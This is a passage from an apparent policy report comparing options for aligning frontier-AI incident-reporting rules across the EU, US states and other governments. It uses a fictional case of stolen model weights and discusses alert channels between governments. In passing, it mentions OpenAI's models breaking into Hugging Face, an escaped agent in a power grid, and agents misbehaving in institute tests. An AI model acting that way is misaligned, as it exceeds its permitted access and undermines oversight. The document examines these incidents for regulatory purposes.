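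Harm from most other AI systems is more local. If hiring software in Lyon rejects candidates unfairly, the victims and the authority that can act are mostly in France. Opponents of a common EU portal make the same point about cyberattacks. CENTR (2026), the association of Europe's national domain-name registries, argues that an EU company typically answers to the authorities of one member state. About a third of the major incidents that EU financial firms reported in 2025 affected more than one country, but finance is unusually international. The case for alignment is therefore much stronger for frontier developers than for the many companies that Article 73 will cover.

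### Whether separate rules waste time and split the evidence

The complaint about time comes mainly from banks, but reports to regulators are only part of their burden. The FSB lists others who expect to hear from a bank during an incident, including the police, cyber insurers, groups that share threat information, customers and the bank's own executives. Aligning regulators' rules would not remove any of those notices.

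A frontier developer has less reason to complain so far. In version B of the fictional case, it must send a first report to five offices, but it can send them all the same document. That is little work for a company with revenue above $500 million. The burden will grow if more governments announce their own rules, as Australia has.

Smaller organizations have a better case. In *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, Geller (2026) reports that representatives of three US infrastructure sectors told the Government Accountability Office that conflicting and redundant cybersecurity rules made their jobs much harder. But reporting an incident can also get a small organization help. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden pointed out in a 2026 paper for the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, that national response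 teams help victims through a crisis as well as taking their reports (*Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*).

The claim about scattered evidence is stronger. In version B, the AI Office, the American states and Germany's cybersecurity authority would each have only part of the evidence. This supports sharing reports, with a common reference number so that officials can match them. Reducing the number of filings would not solve the problem, since five authorities that exchanged their reports would know more than one authority that received a single report and did not share it.

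### What authorities can share without new mandates

Financial supervisors found facts and final reports easier to align than thresholds. The AI laws show a similar split. CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks and found broad agreement that developers should assess and reduce their models' risks and publish a safety framework. The frameworks disagreed about which companies, models and risks to cover. The US bills define catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm.

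The frameworks disagree on reporting thresholds. In version A, for example, only the AI Office is likely to receive a report. Changing that would require new legislation, because a common form, portal or reference number would not affect the thresholds.

The third claim therefore holds for what reports contain, for their later stages and for how authorities pass them on, but not for which events count.

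### The case against

Countries that align their rules too early may lock in the wrong categories. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, says that acting prematurely can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. Gomez and colleagues give evidence that the categories are not ready. When they scored sexualized deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, both reached level 3 out of 5 in several categories, but the scale had no way to add the categories together. They argue that lawmakers set thresholds for the harms that already have definitions and overlook the rest.

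The events of July 2026 support this objection. If the EU had adopted California's definition in 2025 for consistency, neither the EU nor California would have had a clear legal basis for demanding a report when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But the objection is much weaker against standardizing the facts that reports include. The model's version, the date of the theft and the number of people hurt will still be useful after the categories change. Medicine regulators have used the same definition of a serious reaction since 1994 while replacing the electronic format for reports. For now, it makes sense to standardize the facts but not the thresholds.

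Differences between regimes can also help governments learn from each other. CSIS calls the US states "laboratories of democracy", and independent audits are a good example. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 and then removed it, New York dropped a similar one, and Illinois kept its version. If the Illinois audits find problems that companies missed, other states can adopt the requirement. States could also learn from each other's reporting deadlines.

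Experiments are of little use, however, if nobody can compare the results. Because the states keep reports secret and don't ask for the date of discovery, a researcher could not tell whether a shorter deadline produced faster reports. Common data fields would let researchers compare the results, and the states could still keep different deadlines and penalties.

Another risk is that countries will agree on the weakest standard. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch federal framework that would override state AI laws. If Congress passed such a framework without a reporting duty, it would end the differences among American rules by abolishing the rules, and all four American filings in version B would disappear.

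The usual reply is that countries can agree on a minimum and let any country set stricter rules. SB 53 already takes this approach by letting California accept a federal rule only if it is at least as strict. This protects California from a weaker federal rule unless that rule overrides state law.

Leaving things as they are would not keep standards high either. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that companies can easily give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, because the model is the same. They also cite Iradukunda's reply that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so varying them by market would cost too much. Even if Iradukunda is right about safety measures, Christoph's argument fits incident reports well, because they are documentation. A developer can send a detailed report to Brussels and nothing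 to Ottawa at no extra cost.

National security concerns are a harder obstacle. The six governments warned that a single EU collection of all reported weaknesses would be a very significant risk to national security, and they want member states to remain the "sole and direct recipient" of reports. According to CSIS, the United States issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A government that restricts who may use a model is unlikely to tell foreign officials how one was stolen.

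Foreign authorities don't need most of that description. A hospital in Toronto needs to know how the attackers get in and what to switch off, and an authority can send that without naming the developer. Authorities can therefore share warnings more widely than reports. But if a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights, investigators might want to hold back the warning as well, and agreeing on common forms would not change their minds.

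The last objection is that companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, so twenty other countries could align their rules and still have no frontier developer to regulate at home. Schwab and colleagues quote several sceptics. Leicht argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI as a strategic imperative. Researchers at Chatham House think meaningful global coordination will be possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where it can build on existing institutions.

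A government can impose duties on foreign companies that want to sell in its market. Article 55 already applies to American developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both answered to the European Commission about their July incidents. Because frontier developers are concentrated, an agreement could also involve far fewer parties than a treaty would need. The European Commission, California, New York and Illinois could together cover most Western frontier developers. The main gap is China. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer may have nothing to report.

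### Five ways to align, from weak to strong

The table shows how many first reports each option would remove in version B. The developer must file five first reports, two of them in Illinois. No option would remove any later reports, because only the AI Office requires them.

| Option | Working example | Who must agree | Main cost | Filings removed in version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Attack terms on the US cybersecurity agency's form | Each authority, by itself | Staff training; older records harder to compare | 0 |
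| Common form | FIRE, in finance | The authorities | Each gives up its own form | 0, but one document replaces up to four |
| Recognition | SB 53's clause on federal rules | A legislature and an authority on the accepting side | The accepting authority loses its direct report | 0 today; 3 if one American report served all three states |
| Single entry point | The EU's proposed portal | Every authority connected to it, and usually legislators | Building and defending the portal | 0 for the EU portal; 3 for a portal shared by the states; 4 for a worldwide one |
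| Lead authority | European AI Office | Legislatures or treaty parties | The others must trust the leader | 3 among the states; 4 worldwide |

Illinois could remove one filing without consulting anybody, by having one of its two offices forward the report to the other.

**Shared vocabulary.** In November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rewrote its voluntary reporting form to use terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The agency hopes this will help it connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). It needed no other authority's consent, because the vocabulary already existed and many security teams knew it. No catalogue of how AI models and agents fail is as well established. Authorities may also not adopt a shared vocabulary, as few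 adopted the definition of an incident in the financial sector's lexicon.

**A common form** requires a little more of authorities but faces the least opposition of the options. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE calls for one template in line with international standards and complains that uneven deadlines force companies to file premature updates. The six governments that oppose an EU portal want better-aligned templates and deadlines and a common set of data. A common form is a sensible place to start because both supporters and opponents of a portal want one.

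**Recognition** means that one authority accepts a report made under another's rules. California's SB 53 allows this only for federal rules, and no federal rule on AI incidents exists, so the clause currently has no effect. If California designated such a rule, a developer that chose to follow it and then broke it would also violate California law. The state would no longer receive its own report from that developer, but it could still punish violations.

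Recognition generally works in one direction, with the more lenient regime accepting reports made under the stricter one. California could accept New York's report on version B, due on 8 March, because its own isn't due until 20 March. New York could not accept California's without waiting twelve extra days. California could also accept the AI Office's report on the death, due on 15 March, if the Legislature extended the clause to foreign rules. The AI Office could not rely on any state's reports, because the states don't require a theft to be reported until somebody is hurt.

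Under CIRCIA, the US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, a company need not report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar timeframe. This exception applies only if the two agencies have an agreement and a way to share the report, so agencies must negotiate each exception separately.

The exception has not yet helped anyone because the duty has not taken effect. In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule to implement the act, but it missed an October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule. Mascellino reported that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says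 CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The text is not public, so nobody outside government can check this. In October, the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* still listed overlap with other federal, state and international rules among the issues companies might want to raise.

CIRCIA could add to AI developers' reporting burden before reducing it. The 2024 proposal covered larger organizations across the critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology. If the final rule does too, the theft in version B might require a sixth filing, within 72 hours. The exception would not apply, because no other federal agency requires a report.

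**A single entry point** is a website where a company files one report, which is then passed to every authority entitled to it. The European Commission proposed one in November 2025, to be run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It would cover reports under the general cybersecurity directive (NIS2), data protection law, DORA and the rules on critical infrastructure. It would not yet cover AI incidents, according to Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification*. For NIS2 reports, the proposal changes how companies submit them but not the deadline or contents, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* by the law firm Kennedys.

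Some of the opponents' objections were practical. The six governments called the benefits unproven and noted that most organizations operate in only one or a few member states and would gain little from an EU-wide system. They proposed instead a website that tells companies where and when to report but collects no reports. CENTR was more sympathetic to portals and wanted each country to build its own. It thought a central portal would mainly help companies from outside the EU, would attract attackers, and could be disabled by a single mistake. After a February 2026 workshop with more than 150 participants from member states, a debrief in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) concluded that a portal could technically accommodate different national requirements.

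Governments then moved away from the Commission's plan. By June, more than a dozen supported a compromise with an ENISA information point and optional national portals that could exchange data, according to Agence Europe. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in the press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position rejects the EU portal in favour of entry points in each country, with some common provisions on cross-border reports, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In July, CENTR expected the European Parliament to keep the EU portal. Parliament had not agreed its position by 22 October, and it must do so before negotiations with the Council can begin.

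The portal would not remove any of the developer's filings in version B, even if Parliament saved it and added the AI Act to it, because the developer already files with only one EU office. It might save the German hospital a filing, since the hospital may owe separate reports under cybersecurity law and data protection law if the attack made patient records unavailable. A national portal would save the hospital just as much work.

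The proposal also keeps the duty that could require the most notices from the developer. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* points out that a company processing personal data for its customers would still have to tell them about every breach. If the thieves had also copied personal data belonging to all 212 of the developer's business customers, the developer could owe up to 212 notices.

CENTR's main objection to an EU portal is a reason to have one for frontier AI, because nearly all the developers that would use it are based outside the EU and sell in every member state. The EU recognized this when it wrote Article 55, which requires these developers to report to the AI Office instead of 27 national authorities.

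**A lead authority** receives the report, asks the follow-up questions and keeps the other authorities informed. This saves more work than a portal, which sends one report to several authorities that may each question the developer separately. The AI Office is the closest working example for AI. EU data protection law also uses lead authorities. A company whose main establishment is in an EU country deals with that country's authority, which leads on cross-border cases. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority and may have to notify several authorities.

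Relying on a lead authority is risky because everyone depends on its speed and judgement. If the three states let California lead under its present rules, the report on version B would arrive on 20 March, and New York would hear twelve days later than it does now. A lead authority would need to adopt the shortest deadline in the group and be required to forward reports, which some national authorities reportedly failed to do in DORA's first year.

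Making the developer's home government the lead authority worldwide would eliminate more filings than any other option, but it is the least realistic. The US government would decide what the German government learns about an American company's failure. No US federal agency receives these reports, so the US government would first have to create a reporting requirement, which it has so far opposed.

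### Alerts between governments

Governments can also warn each other directly, whatever their companies have to file. This removes no filings in version B, but it would help countries such as Canada, which have no right to the developer's report.

The oldest useful model is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union had made no public announcement until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days after the explosion. The convention's timing fits Chatham House's prediction that cooperation follows a crisis. A country must notify others "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety there. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident,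 and then details such as the likely cause and the weather.

The convention costs little to run, but it relies on the country where an accident happens to report it honestly. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the region around the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had occurred, and no government notified the agency of a release. Neighbouring countries still knew about it because radiation leaves a measurable trace. A stolen copy of a model leaves no such trace, so an AI convention would depend even more on governments that would prefer not to report.

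The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations are a better model for AI. Governments must report even a single case of four listed diseases: smallpox, wild polio, SARS and any new type of human influenza. For other events, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Gomez and colleagues modelled their criterion for immediate escalation on the list of four diseases.

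The WHO can also act on unofficial information and ask a government to confirm it, without waiting for a formal notification, and this may be the most useful feature to copy. On 31 December 2019, its office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on a website of the Wuhan health authorities. It asked for details the next day and received them on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours.

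Governments have good reason to fear being the first to report. After South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from the region within days. Similarly, if a government admitted that a domestic company's model had been stolen, other countries might block that company's products. An AI agreement could ask its members not to restrict a model solely because its home government had sent an alert, though this would be hard to enforce.

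In version B, the delay would come mostly from the company's reporting duties. The developer sees a sign of the theft at 09:00 on Wednesday 3 March, and the EU's Code gives it until Monday 8 March to report. Even if the government then forwarded the report within 24 hours, the alert might not go out until Tuesday, eight days after the attack. If the developer had to report a suspected theft within 24 hours, the alert could go out by Friday 5 March. In the United States, it is also unclear whether California could send the alert abroad, and the federal government might not have heard about the theft.

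The US–China channel is the only alert system designed specifically for AI incidents and the only one that connects the two leading countries. The United States announced it in September 2026 along with a regular dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Only two governments had to agree to it. Little is public about what counts as an incident or who answers the call. Who answers matters because China has refused such calls before, including one from the US defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart in February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon. The channel would be most valuable for an incident that each side might mistake for an attack by the other, such as an escaped agent in a power grid. It does not help other countries, whose hospitals might be affected next.

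International bodies that work on AI do not yet offer a substitute. The OECD publishes definitions, a proposed reporting form and an incident monitor. The monitor relies on news reports, so the OECD generally learns of an incident when the public does. The G7's code of conduct for advanced AI asks developers to work towards sharing information about incidents. The OECD also runs a voluntary questionnaire for the G7 in which companies can describe how they manage incidents, but it is not a system for reporting individual incidents.

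National AI institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which focuses on how to test models. Its members are probably the officials best able to understand a technical warning, and some, like the UK's AI Security Institute, have seen agents misbehave in their own tests. It would take them very little effort to keep a list of contacts who answer at night and a short list of incidents that members always report to each other. The network does not include China, and many of its members cannot legally require developers to report, so they could pass on only what companies or other authorities chose to tell them.
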